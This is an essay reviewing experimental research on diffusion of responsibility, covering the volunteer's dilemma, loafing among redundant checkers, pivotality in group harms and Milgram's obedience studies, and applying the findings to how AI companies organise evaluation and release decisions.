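In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But groups with no volunteers became rarer as group size increased, while the theory predicts that they become more common. Goeree and colleagues explain this by assuming that people's choices are partly random. If everyone has a small chance of volunteering for reasons the theory leaves out, a large group will probably contain someone who does.

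Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, made the game more like an emergency. One participant, the victim, steadily lost money until another participant paid a fixed amount to stop the loss. When only one person could help, most did so at once. When two could help, most waited several seconds, and when four could, they waited longer still and were less likely to help at all.

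Campos-Mercade concludes from the delays that participants were mainly waiting for each other to help. A person who hopes somebody else will pay has a reason to wait. If having others present only made people feel less guilty about doing nothing, some would stop helping, but those who still meant to help would have no reason to delay. Participants also knew exactly what the victim was losing, so they could not have been looking to others for a sign of whether help was needed.

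Victims nevertheless got help sooner and more often in the larger groups. About 30% of participants never helped anyone, but a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people. If groups form at random, the chance that nobody present would ever help is 30% with one bystander, 9% with two, and less than 1% with four.

Very large groups do not follow the theory closely either. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2019), groups of three to about 100 people played the game once, and individuals' readiness to volunteer did not simply fall as the groups grew.

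This gives companies some reason to tell more employees about a risk. Each may be less likely to speak up, but the group is more likely to include someone who will. The delay is more worrying. In the laboratory, waiting a few seconds cost the victim a little money. But if a launch is due on Friday, an employee who waits until Monday to see whether a colleague objects will miss the chance to stop it.

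### Several people checking the same system

A fault has to be found before anyone can report it, so many organisations follow the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to check or approve important work. Extra checkers catch many more faults if they work independently. One evaluator who catches 80% of faults misses 20%, but three such evaluators all miss the same fault only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time.

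But the evaluators may relax if they know that others are checking too. If each of the three catches only 40% of faults, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%, slightly more than the 20% that one careful evaluator misses. The three match the careful evaluator when each catches about 41.5% of faults, which is the solution to (1 − p)^3 = 0.2, where p is each person's catch rate.

| Evaluators | Each one catches | Faults missed per 1,000 |
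|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 200 |
| Three | 80% | 8 |
| Three | 41.5% | 200 |
| Three | 40% | 216 |

Three evaluators would thus have to lose almost half their effectiveness before they did worse than one. Two could lose less, and would break even at about 55%. The arithmetic does not support the idea that extra checkers are generally useless, but an organisation that counts signatures and assumes a 0.8% miss rate may be wrong by a factor of more than 20.

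Even if no one reduces their effort, three evaluators who use the same test will tend to miss the same faults. Suppose that the test cannot reveal 10% of faults and that each evaluator finds about 89% of the rest, so each still finds about 80% of all faults. Together the three miss about 10.1% of faults, compared with 0.8% if their misses were independent. Adding evaluators who use the same test would hardly reduce that figure, but using a different test might.

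### Do checkers relax?

Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort on a shared task than one would alone. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. Loafing tends to be worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner is known to be good at the task, and when everyone is doing the same thing. All three conditions can hold when people check each other's work.

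Dietlind Cymek tested the four-eyes principle in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected to be evaluated only as a team checked the system less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, the pairs did no better than individuals.

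A drop of that size can cancel most of the benefit of adding a second person. If a lone monitor catches 80% of failures, a 25% reduction lowers each partner's rate to 60%. Two independent partners would then miss 16% of failures, compared with 20% for the lone monitor.

Other pairs in the same study expected to hear afterwards how well each partner had done. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, and together they found more failures. An earlier Berlin experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that people with a partner checked less and missed more, and that expecting individual feedback reduced the problem. The loafing seems to depend more on whether anyone will see each person's own work than on having a partner.

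People can also do less when their partner is a robot. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half of them worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had apparently already inspected and marked for defects. The robot made no errors for the first three quarters of the session, then missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

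The two groups uncovered about the same area of the pictures and spent about the same time on them. They also rated their effort and sense of responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working with the robot searched just as much but paid less attention to what they saw. If that is right, a company could not detect the problem from timesheets or by asking its evaluators whether they felt responsible.

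The study was small and measured felt responsibility with a single question, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. It also had no human partner for comparison. The students may have learned to trust a machine that had been right for an hour, which is reasonable and somewhat different from leaving the work to a teammate. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use the term "algorithmic loafing" for the related habit of accepting a machine's recommendations without thinking about them. A caseworker who reviews the benefits model's flags would face the same temptation.

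### Double-checking in medicine and industry

Hospitals rely heavily on second checks, such as having two radiologists read the same mammogram or two nurses calculate the same drug dose. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews the research on these checks, and the evidence is inconclusive. Some mammography studies found that a second reader detected slightly more cancers. Others found no difference, or found that extra false alarms outweighed the gain. In interviews about drug doses, staff described feeling less responsible, skipping the second check when short of time, and deferring to senior colleagues. But the mammography studies did not measure how hard each radiologist looked, so they cannot show that reduced effort caused the disappointing results.

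In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) found only nine quantitative studies outside medicine, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual searches. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Industries have used two-person checks for decades with little evidence from these fields that they work, but nine studies, mostly of only fair quality, do not make a strong case for abandoning them.

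Cymek's own 2024 experiments gave a more favourable result. Participants searched imitation mammograms for a hidden letter E, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. In one experiment, where neither partner could see what the other had found, they searched as carefully as people working alone. The pairs found 71% of the targets, against 40% for individuals, which was slightly better than expected from two people searching independently.

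In the other experiment, the second inspector saw marks that seemed to come from a highly reliable partner. Second inspectors spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, people working alone 7.6, and first inspectors 8.9. The second inspectors were therefore not clearly loafing, and the first may have worked harder because someone would see their results. When the marks stopped appearing in the last part of the experiment, pairs still found 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for individuals. In both experiments, the pairs also raised more false alarms.

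These results differ from the 2018 ones partly because the participants had only one task. Cymek suggests that people with a heavy workload are more tempted to put less effort into a check that someone else is also doing. In two earlier experiments on chemical production, where participants also had other tasks, second inspectors cut their effort sharply when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts, but not when the verdicts were hidden. An AI evaluation team that reads a trusted team's results before starting its own tests therefore risks putting less effort into them, and could avoid that risk by testing first.

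The people in these checking experiments were looking for letters, scratches and faulty readings, and nobody would have suffered if they had missed one. The experiments are evidence about care, which moral restraint requires, but they didn't test whether people hold back from doing wrong.

### Safeguards that make things worse

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* sets out the three ways Sagan thought this could happen.

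Adding guards can weaken security through shirking, in which guards relax because they expect others to do the job. It can also increase the risk of a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats all the safeguards together. A second engine protects an aircraft against engine failure, but every additional engine could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Among guards, the equivalent is an infiltrator. If one recruit in a thousand is working for terrorists, a force of ten has about a 1% chance of including one, and a force of a hundred has nearly a 10% chance. An AI company takes a similar risk when it gives more people access to an unreleased model for testing, since any of them could leak it.

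Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, which means taking greater risks because the safeguards seem strong.

Yellman thought Sagan's article exaggerated the dangers of redundancy. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy at all, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job if the others fail. Data on nuclear security are scarce, so Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force that grows whenever people feel unsafe. In the simulation, infiltration could make security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted much of the extra manpower and worsened the damage from infiltration. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common-mode error. These results follow from relationships Ghaffarzadegan built into the model, so they show that Sagan's argument is coherent but don't measure how often such failures happen.

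Overcompensation could be more serious when the person taking the risk does not know how well the checkers are working. A deployer who believes that three evaluation teams have together caught 99.2% of the faults may approve a use of the benefits model that would have seemed reckless after a single test. If each team has relaxed and catches only 40%, the deployer is taking a larger risk while relying on a check slightly worse than that single test.

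## Do people join in a harm more readily when their own choice is not decisive?

People join in a harm more readily when it is likely to happen without them. This may be because they care less about the victims, or because they care just as much but see that refusing would achieve less.

In the seizure experiment, any one bystander could get help, whatever the others did. In other situations, any one wrongdoer is enough to cause the harm, so a person who refuses to take part cannot be sure of preventing it.

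### The mouse experiment

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 to agree to the killing of a mouse. Participants saw a video of gas killing four mice, and knew that a mouse they saved would live for about two years. They learned only afterwards that a laboratory had bred the mice for research, could not use them, and would normally have killed them all.

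In one condition, 124 people each decided alone about one mouse. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight without communicating. Anyone who took the money kept it whatever the rest of the group did, but if even one person took it, all eight of the group's mice died. Falk and colleagues compare this to a firing squad, in which one shot is enough to kill.

Among people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every group included someone who took it, so every mouse in the group condition died. A difference this large between the two percentages would arise by chance about 4% of the time, which is only moderately strong evidence.

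A second experiment gave a clearer result. People chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. In the group condition, the charity received €120 if all eight members gave up their money, and nothing otherwise. Of the 121 people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of the 120 who decided in groups. None of the 15 groups made a donation.

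### What a refusal achieves

A person deciding alone saves one mouse by refusing the money. In a group of eight, refusing saves all eight mice if the seven others also refuse, and otherwise saves none. If each of the others independently takes the money with probability q, a refusal in the group saves 8(1 − q)^7 mice on average.

| Chance that each of the others takes the money | Chance that a refusal is pivotal | Mice saved by refusing, on average |
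|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.8% | 3.83 |
| 25.7% | 12.5% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 8.2% | 0.66 |
| 46% | 1.3% | 0.11 |
| 58.6% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

If the others behave as people do alone, q is 46%, and giving up €10 saves about a ninth of a mouse on average, which works out to about €93 per mouse. A person who would pay €10 to save a mouse, but not €93, will refuse the money when deciding alone and take it in a group, without caring any less about mice.

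Falk and colleagues put this into a simple model. Let c be the moral cost to a person of the mice's deaths, measured against the benefit of €10, and let p be the chance that the person is pivotal. Taking the money is worth 1 − c, since the mice certainly die. Refusing is worth −(1 − p)c, since the mice die anyway unless the person is pivotal. Taking the money is at least as good as refusing if

1 − c ≥ −(1 − p)c

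which simplifies to c ≤ 1/p. Someone who decides alone has p = 1, and so takes the money only if c is no more than 1. If p is 10%, even a person with a c of 10 takes it.

In this model, people are more likely to take the money if their conscience is weaker (a lower c) or if their choice has a smaller effect (a lower p), so the difference between 46.0% and 58.6% cannot show which of them changed.

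The fall in p can cause further falls. Some people would take the money even if they were alone, which makes everyone else less likely to be pivotal. Some people with a slightly higher c then take the money too, which lowers p again. Falk and colleagues estimate that, with enough experience, almost everyone who weighs consequences would end up taking the money in a group of eight.

Smaller groups may show more restraint. When three people decide about the same eight mice, the estimates allow three self-consistent outcomes, in which 14%, 66% or 86% take the money. In a group this small, people who expect their colleagues to refuse have a good reason to refuse as well.

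### What people believed

Immediately after choosing, group members estimated the chance that all seven others had refused. Those who gave lower estimates were much more likely to have taken the money (rank correlation −0.54), as the model predicts if people's consciences are unchanged. Most estimates were far too high. A quarter of participants put the chance above 35%, but given how often people actually refused, it was about 0.2%.

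These beliefs allow a rough test of whether the smaller expected effect of refusing fully explains the result. A person who believes there is a 12.5% chance that their choice is decisive expects a refusal to save 8 × 0.125 = 1 mouse, the same as when deciding alone. If people cared only about the average number of mice saved, about 46% of those with this belief should take the money. Falk and colleagues' fitted curve implies that about 64% would.

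Being in a group may therefore have weakened people's concern for the mice. But they may also care less than eight times as much about eight mice as about one, which would make a one-in-eight chance of saving eight worth less to them than saving one for certain. Some may also have disliked giving up money while others in the group kept theirs. A better test would have people decide alone about eight mice, with a set random chance that their refusal counts.

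Participants' beliefs about others may also have followed from their own choices, since someone who has just taken the money has a motive to think that others did the same. To test this, Falk and colleagues paid 87 uninvolved people to predict the results of the charity experiment. On average, their estimates were close to the participants' own, so participants in general were not inventing an excuse. The averages could still match if those who took the money guessed lower than they otherwise would have and those who refused guessed higher.

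In both experiments, about 18% of those who thought they had no chance of being pivotal still refused the money, so some people's restraint did not depend on those odds.

### Choosing again and choosing in turn

The charity participants unexpectedly got to choose again after the groups had learned whether their donation had survived. The share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups, to about 71%, but by less than one point among people deciding alone, so repetition alone evidently did not make people more selfish. Group members whose estimate of their own influence had fallen were the most likely to keep the money the second time.

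In another version, 240 people in 30 groups chose one after another, and each could see what earlier members had done. This is better evidence about cause and effect because people learned how much influence they had from others' choices rather than guessing. In the first round, 153 people found that someone had already destroyed the donation, and 145 (95%) kept their money. Of the 87 who could still preserve the donation, 28 (32%) kept their money, slightly less than the 39.7% who did so when deciding alone.

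So belonging to a group did not in itself make people more selfish, although the larger donation at stake may have hidden a small effect. That 145 people kept their money after the donation had failed is only weak evidence that they lacked restraint, because by then keeping it cost the charity nothing.

Even so, only two of the 30 groups made a donation. In the first round, 43% of those who chose first kept the money, similar to people deciding alone. In the second round, 77% kept it, after most of those who had given it up had seen the donation fail anyway.

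### Shocks set by a group

People can also choose how much harm to do. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, describes an experiment that he published with Underwood and Fromson in 1975. Participants acted as supervisors who could punish a team of problem solvers with what they wrongly believed were electric shocks of varying strength. Some supervisors set the punishment alone and others jointly. The researchers also varied whether they described the problem solvers in humanising, neutral or animal-like terms.

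Supervisors gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the punishment, and much stronger shocks when they had also heard a dehumanising description of the people being punished. Bandura attributes the first effect to moral disengagement, because each member of a group can blame the harm on the others. However, a person who sets a shock jointly also has less influence over its strength, so we cannot tell from the severity of the shocks whether supervisors had weaker moral restraint or were responding to their smaller influence.

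The supervisors' statements are more suggestive. Those who were individually responsible for punishing humanised people rarely made excuses, and all of them disapproved of such punishment. Those who jointly punished dehumanised people often justified it. But the two groups differed both in whether responsibility was shared and in whether the people punished were dehumanised, and people may make excuses because they have behaved harshly. The comparison therefore does not show that sharing the decision was enough to change how supervisors judged it.

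### Lying in pairs

People may also do wrong together for reasons unrelated to whether their own choice is decisive. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had pairs of students play a dice game for 20 rounds. One player privately rolled a die and reported the number. The partner saw the report, then privately rolled another die and reported that number. If the reports matched, each player earned that number in euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

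Pairs reported matches in 81.5% of rounds, though honest pairs would match in only 16.7%. People who played both parts alone reported matches in 55%. Having less influence over the outcome cannot explain the difference between pairs and people playing alone, because the player who reported last in each pair could always produce a match by lying.

One possible explanation is shared profit, since a lie told in a pair benefits two people. Another is loyalty to a partner, especially one who seems to have lied already. When the player who reported last earned a fixed €1, matches fell to about 42% of rounds. That is still far above the honest rate, so some people lied purely for their partner's benefit. Matches fell by a similar amount when the first player had the fixed payment instead, even though the second still had the same personal incentive to lie. Lying was therefore most common when both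 players stood to gain.

Five of the first players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 partners did so. The first five partners may have acted out of loyalty, but matching a six also pays the most. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the main condition in *The collaborative roots of corruption* and found a similar but smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

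*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 10,923 participants across 123 experimental conditions. On a scale where 0 means honesty and 100 means the most profitable lie, groups scored about 36 on average. Groups whose members all earned the same amount did not lie significantly more than other groups, which weakens the case that shared profit drives group lying. But partners tended to lie together. In repeated dice games, 68% of second players lied to the maximum when their partner had done so, compared with 26% when their partner had not.

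Leib and colleagues found no significant difference in lying between groups of two and groups of three. This is slight evidence against the idea that people feel less responsible as a group grows, though one extra person is a small change. Groups also lied less when the money came from a charity or other participants than when it came only from the researchers' budget. Games in which only the researchers lose money may therefore overstate how readily coworkers would join in harming someone.

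Loyalty and shared profit are hard to separate as motives for lying, since the partner a person is loyal to usually profits from the lie. Both could lead an evaluator to soften a test result so that colleagues can launch on time. Both motives would remain even if the evaluator's approval decided whether the launch went ahead.

### Who is pivotal under different release rules?

A company's release rules affect how likely each person's choice is to decide the outcome. Suppose three managers decide whether to launch the benefits model, which would wrongly suspend payments to 2,940 people. One manager is thinking of refusing, and the other two each independently approve with the same probability.

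| Rule for launching | A refusal is pivotal if | Colleagues 50% likely to approve | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one manager can launch | Both colleagues refuse | 25% | 4% | 0.25% |
| A majority must approve | The colleagues disagree | 50% | 32% | 9.5% |
| All three must approve | Both colleagues approve | 25% | 64% | 90% |

If each colleague is 80% likely to approve, a manager's refusal prevents an average of about 118 wrongful suspensions when any one manager can launch, 941 under majority voting and 1,882 when approval must be unanimous. A manager with the same conscience therefore has 16 times as much reason to refuse under the unanimity rule as under the first.

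The mouse experiment most resembles a company in which several managers can each approve a launch alone. A team refused by one manager can ask another. Falk and colleagues give the similar example of someone offering a bribe, who needs only one corrupt official. Similarly, one employee with access to a model's files can leak them, however careful the others are.

Competition between companies can also take this form. If several companies could release a model that helps attackers, and attackers need only one, a company that holds back prevents the harm only if all the others hold back too. Anthropic's "marginal risk" argument relies on similar reasoning. But this reasoning applies fully only to all-or-nothing harms, like the deaths of the eight mice. If two agencies adopt the benefits model, each suspends payments to its own claimants, so either agency can spare its claimants by refusing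 the model, whatever the other does.

When a release requires several signatures, each signer's refusal is decisive. At Anthropic, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both be satisfied, either can block a release, but an evaluator's warning is decisive only if it changes an executive's mind.

Requiring everyone's agreement also brings back the bystander problem. People can no longer excuse themselves by saying the others will launch the system anyway, but they can still assume somebody else will stop it if it is dangerous.

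A manager who signs last, after seeing the other signatures, cannot use either excuse. The charity experiment offers some evidence that this matters. In the second round of choosing in turn, people who could still save the donation were about 13 percentage points less likely to keep the money for each place later in the order. But few donations survived long enough to test this well, and place in the order made no clear difference in the first round, before people had experience of the game.

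## Do people obey more readily when they only assist or cannot see the victim?

People following orders go further in hurting someone when the victim is in another room, and probably further still when somebody else performs the final act. Being ordered to continue seems to matter more than either. In the best-known obedience experiments, almost all participants stopped early when nobody told them to continue.

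The people who took money at the expense of a mouse or a charity had nobody telling them to do it, but most people in an AI development pipeline have a manager who wants the work finished.

### Milgram's procedure

In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram began recruiting people for what he called a study of memory and learning at Yale University. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first of 23 versions of the experiment. The 40 participants were men aged 20 to 50, including postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers. Each received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened after he arrived.

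Each participant met a friendly middle-aged man who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. They drew lots, which Milgram had rigged so that the participant always became the "teacher" and the other man the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. He then showed the teacher a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 volts ("Slight Shock") to 450 volts, two steps beyond the switches marked "Danger: Severe Shock". The teacher felt a real 45-volt shock as a sample, but the learner never received any shocks.

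The teacher tested the learner's memory for pairs of words, and had to press the next switch up after each wrong answer. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

In Milgram's experiment, 26 of the 40 participants went up to 450 volts. None of the 14 psychology students he asked to predict the result guessed more than 3%. Like the silent bystanders in the seizure experiment, the participants who obeyed were not indifferent, and many sweated, trembled and stuttered as they continued.

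### How far away the victim is

In later versions, Milgram brought the learner closer:

| Where the learner was | Participants who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Next room, unheard except for pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Next room, crying out | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Same room, with the participant holding his hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked these counts against Milgram's original data sheets and combined 21 of his conditions, with 740 participants. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature of a condition changed the odds of full obedience, holding the other features constant. Obedience fell as the learner came closer (linear coefficient −1.14, p = .001). In the raw counts, the odds of going to 450 volts were 26 to 14 with the unheard learner and 12 to 28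 with physical contact, about a fourfold drop.

Hearing the learner's voice made almost no difference, but even the "unheard" learner pounded on the wall after the shocks of 300 and 315 volts and then stopped answering. Nobody refused before the pounding began, and nine of the 14 who refused did so directly after one of those two shocks. So a sign of suffering could prompt a refusal even through a wall.

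Milgram ran his conditions one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. Dolinski and Grzyb randomly assigned 160 participants in a 2024 experiment, which ended at 150 volts for ethical reasons. According to SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience*, 70 of 80 people obeyed every instruction when the learner was in another room, compared with 57 of 80 when he was beside them. If the learner's location had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

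A wall also makes it easier to doubt that anyone is being hurt. If that doubt were the whole explanation, distance would affect what people know and not their conscience. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) removed the doubt by testing people who all knew that the learner was a computer-generated woman. Twenty-three participants could see and hear her, and she protested as the shocks grew stronger. The other 11 met her briefly at the start and then saw only her typed answers.

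All 11 people who could not see the learner gave all 20 shocks, compared with 17 of the 23 who could see her. This is weak evidence because the groups were small and three of the six who stopped early had given 19 shocks. However, 12 of the 23 who could see her said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 who could not. Seeing and hearing a victim can evidently trouble people even when it tells them nothing new about the harm. But the hidden learner never protested, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing her from the effect of hearing her object.

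In a 2017 study by Abraham Rutchick and colleagues, participants believed they were operating a machine that killed ladybirds. They killed more ladybirds when they operated the machine remotely than when they were in the same room as it. Participants could not have doubted that they were doing the killing, but few people feel about a ladybird as they would about a person.

Social distance matters as well as physical distance. In one little-known condition of Milgram's experiment, the learner was a friend or relative of the participant. Only three of 20 participants went to 450 volts, even though the learner was in the next room as usual. Tomasz Grzyb told Holistic News, in *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, that among 15 variations he and Dariusz Dolinski had run with about 700 people, creating a sense of unity between teacher and learner reduced obedience the most. An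 agency might therefore restrain its designers more by making claimants seem like people they know than by seating the designers closer to them.

### Leaving the final act to someone else

In the version of Milgram's experiment that most resembles a divided workplace, the participant read out the words while an accomplice posing as another volunteer pressed the shock switches. The accomplice continued to the end unless the participant refused to take part. Of 40 participants, 37 kept taking part up to 450 volts.

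In the regression, this indirect role multiplied the odds of full obedience by about nine (coefficient 2.22, p = .001). The estimate is very imprecise, and a multiplier anywhere from about 2.5 to 34 would fit the data. It also rests entirely on those 40 people, because no other condition gave the participant an indirect role, so anything else unusual about that condition would look like an effect of indirectness.

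The willing colleague was unusual, and a person who sees somebody else carry on without objecting may conclude that the shocks are acceptable. In another of Milgram's conditions, the participant pressed the switches himself while two accomplices urged him to continue, and 29 of 40 went to 450 volts. A gap as large as the one between 29 and 37 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so encouragement from colleagues is unlikely to explain all 37.

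The participant's power to stop the harm may also have differed between the two roles. Someone who presses the switch can end the shocks by letting go, but someone who only reads out words may suppose that the others could continue without them. Refusing then seems to achieve less, as it did for people deciding in groups of eight about mice. Milgram's result cannot show whether the 37 who obeyed felt less responsible or thought refusing would be useless.

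In Australia in 1974, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann compared "transmitters", who passed on the experimenter's orders to give shocks, with "executants", who pressed the switches. About 54% of the transmitters obeyed to the end, compared with 28% of the executants. The difference appeared among both men (68% against 40%) and women (40% against 16%).

This result came from a different laboratory and a somewhat different task, so the evidence for an effect of indirectness does not come only from Milgram's 40 people. The same two explanations are still possible, since a transmitter also works with someone else who could refuse.

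### When most people refused

Several of Milgram's other conditions produced far less obedience:

| What changed | Participants who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The participant chose the shock level | 1 of 40 (3%) |
| Two fellow teachers refused to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Three teachers proposed shocks, and the lowest proposal applied | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| Two experimenters disagreed about continuing | 4 of 20 (20%) |
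| The experimenter left, giving a phone number | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| The experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (38%) |

Participants who could choose the shock level were allowed to use any switch, and the learner was in the next room, as in the standard version. Only one used the highest switch. Distance and permission were not enough to make people cruel without someone urging them on. In the regression, the lack of an order to increase the shocks had the largest effect (coefficient −2.79).

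The experimenter's presence matters too. In Dolinski and Grzyb's randomised experiment, 69 of 80 people obeyed fully with the experimenter in the room and 59 of 80 with him elsewhere, though chance would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time. (The university's counts for the learner's position and the experimenter's position differ by one person in total, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

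Full obedience became rarer when more people were involved and some of them objected, which is an important exception to the idea that dividing a task weakens restraint. Two colleagues who refuse show that refusing is possible, and two authorities who disagree leave the participant with no clear order to follow. However, seeing only one person refuse may not be enough. Econlib (2017) quotes Jerry Burger, who repeated the experiment in a shorter form and found that this had no apparent effect.

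Milgram came closest to testing a shared decision in the condition where three people each proposed a shock level. Two were accomplices, who spoke first and always proposed a stronger shock. The lowest proposal applied, so the participant could keep the shock down without the others' agreement, just as a manager can hold up a launch that requires their signature. Seven participants still agreed to every increase up to 450 volts, compared with one among those who chose alone. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 20.

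If the difference is real, acting with others can weaken restraint even when everyone keeps a veto. But the accomplices both shared the decision and pressed for stronger shocks, so either could explain the difference. The fall from 25 of 40 participants in the standard version also does not show that a veto protects victims, because the experimenter was no longer ordering each increase.

### How far to trust the experiments

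Milgram's groups were small, and he did not design his conditions as a systematic set. In two conditions that differed only in which actors played the experimenter and the learner, 26 of 40 people obeyed fully in one and 20 of 40 in the other. Differences of five or six people between his other conditions may therefore mean little. The regression also suggests that people obeyed an illegitimate authority more than a legitimate one. Nick Haslam and colleagues think this surprising result may come from overlap between the features they coded.

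Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four scripted replies to keep people going, so some "obedient" participants had faced more pressure than the published procedure describes. In *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), Lönnqvist argues that Milgram also adjusted the procedure to obtain high obedience and edited his film of the experiment to play down resistance. Lönnqvist still accepts that the studies show that situations influence behaviour.

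People have long argued about whether the participants believed the shocks were real. Milgram asked the first 40 how painful the last few shocks had been, and their average answer was 13.4 on a 14-point scale. Researchers who reanalysed his data wrote in Scientific American that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the set-up.

Other records suggest the opposite. Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, compared participants who fully believed they were causing pain with those who did not. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* reports that the believers gave weaker shocks on average in 18 of 23 variations. According to *The Psychologist*, Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to interviews recorded just after 91 of the sessions and found that most participants expressed doubt that anyone had been seriously harmed.

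These findings conflict less than they seem to. The experimenter told participants that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent damage, so a participant could believe the shocks hurt without thinking they would injure anyone. People who have just done something shameful also have a reason to say they never thought it was serious. Still, if doubt raised obedience, Milgram's totals overstate how many people would knowingly do serious harm when ordered to.

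### Why did people obey?

Milgram argued, most fully in 1974, that people under an authority can enter an "agentic state". They stop seeing themselves as responsible for their actions and see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes. If he was right, a chain of command weakens restraint by making people feel less responsible. The worry about divided work assumes the same mechanism.

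The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher disagree. In their account, which they call "engaged followership", people continue because they identify with the experimenter and the scientific purpose, and think they are contributing to something worthwhile. People stop when they identify more with the learner.

In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) argue against the agentic state, the idea that people simply surrender to authority. The experimenter's reply that most resembled an order, "You have no other choice", almost always led to a refusal, whereas people who had surrendered to authority should obey a direct order most readily. The same thing happened when 14 professional actors, playing characters they had developed, went through Milgram's procedure without knowing what was coming. Of the ten who heard that reply, nine stopped at once. They had already resisted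 three milder requests, which could explain the refusals, but an experiment that gave different people different replies also found the order least effective.

The actors who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner tended to give stronger shocks (correlation 0.56). This supports engaged followership only slightly, because there were just 14 actors, they were playing a part, and they rated their loyalties afterwards.

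Another objection is that people under Milgram's pressure kept paying attention to the victim. For *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) recorded 40 men reading the possible answers to a virtual learner. The men said the correct answer more loudly than the wrong ones, apparently to help the learner avoid a shock. A control group reading the same words with no learner present stressed the correct answer less. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues think this refutes the agentic state.

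The loud answers refute the version of Milgram's idea in which a person in an agentic state loses sight of the victim. They are compatible with the version in Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, in which a person can see the victim's pain, feel wretched about it, and still think the experimenter is responsible for it. The responsibility ratings that Milgram collected afterwards give this second version only mixed support.

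Grzyb and Dolinski also answer the argument about orders, saying that a polite request from an authority can work as a command and that telling people they had no choice contradicted an earlier promise that they could withdraw. They cite an experiment against engaged followership in which people obeyed as much when told the purpose was commercial marketing as when told it was science. They add that experts who read a description of one of Milgram's best-known conditions expected participants to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, although most participants in that condition obeyed.

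One experiment tested whether people would obey less if they had some responsibility for the learner's mistakes. Forty participants first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables, and another 40 only examined him. Of those who had taught him, 31 went to the final switch, at 150 volts, compared with 36 of those who had only examined him. The difference was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant (p = .13), and a Bayesian analysis of the same counts favoured no difference by about seven to one.

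The experimenter did have to urge the teachers on more often (p = .025), which suggests they were more reluctant. But teaching someone may also create a bond with them, and Grzyb and Dolinski did not ask participants how responsible they felt. The experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that felt responsibility explains obedience.

Recordings of the original sessions also cast doubt on engaged followership. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy found widespread rule-breaking on tapes from four of Milgram's conditions, according to PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026). We might expect people devoted to the science to run its memory test properly, although someone who breaks the rules to help the learner could still believe in the project.

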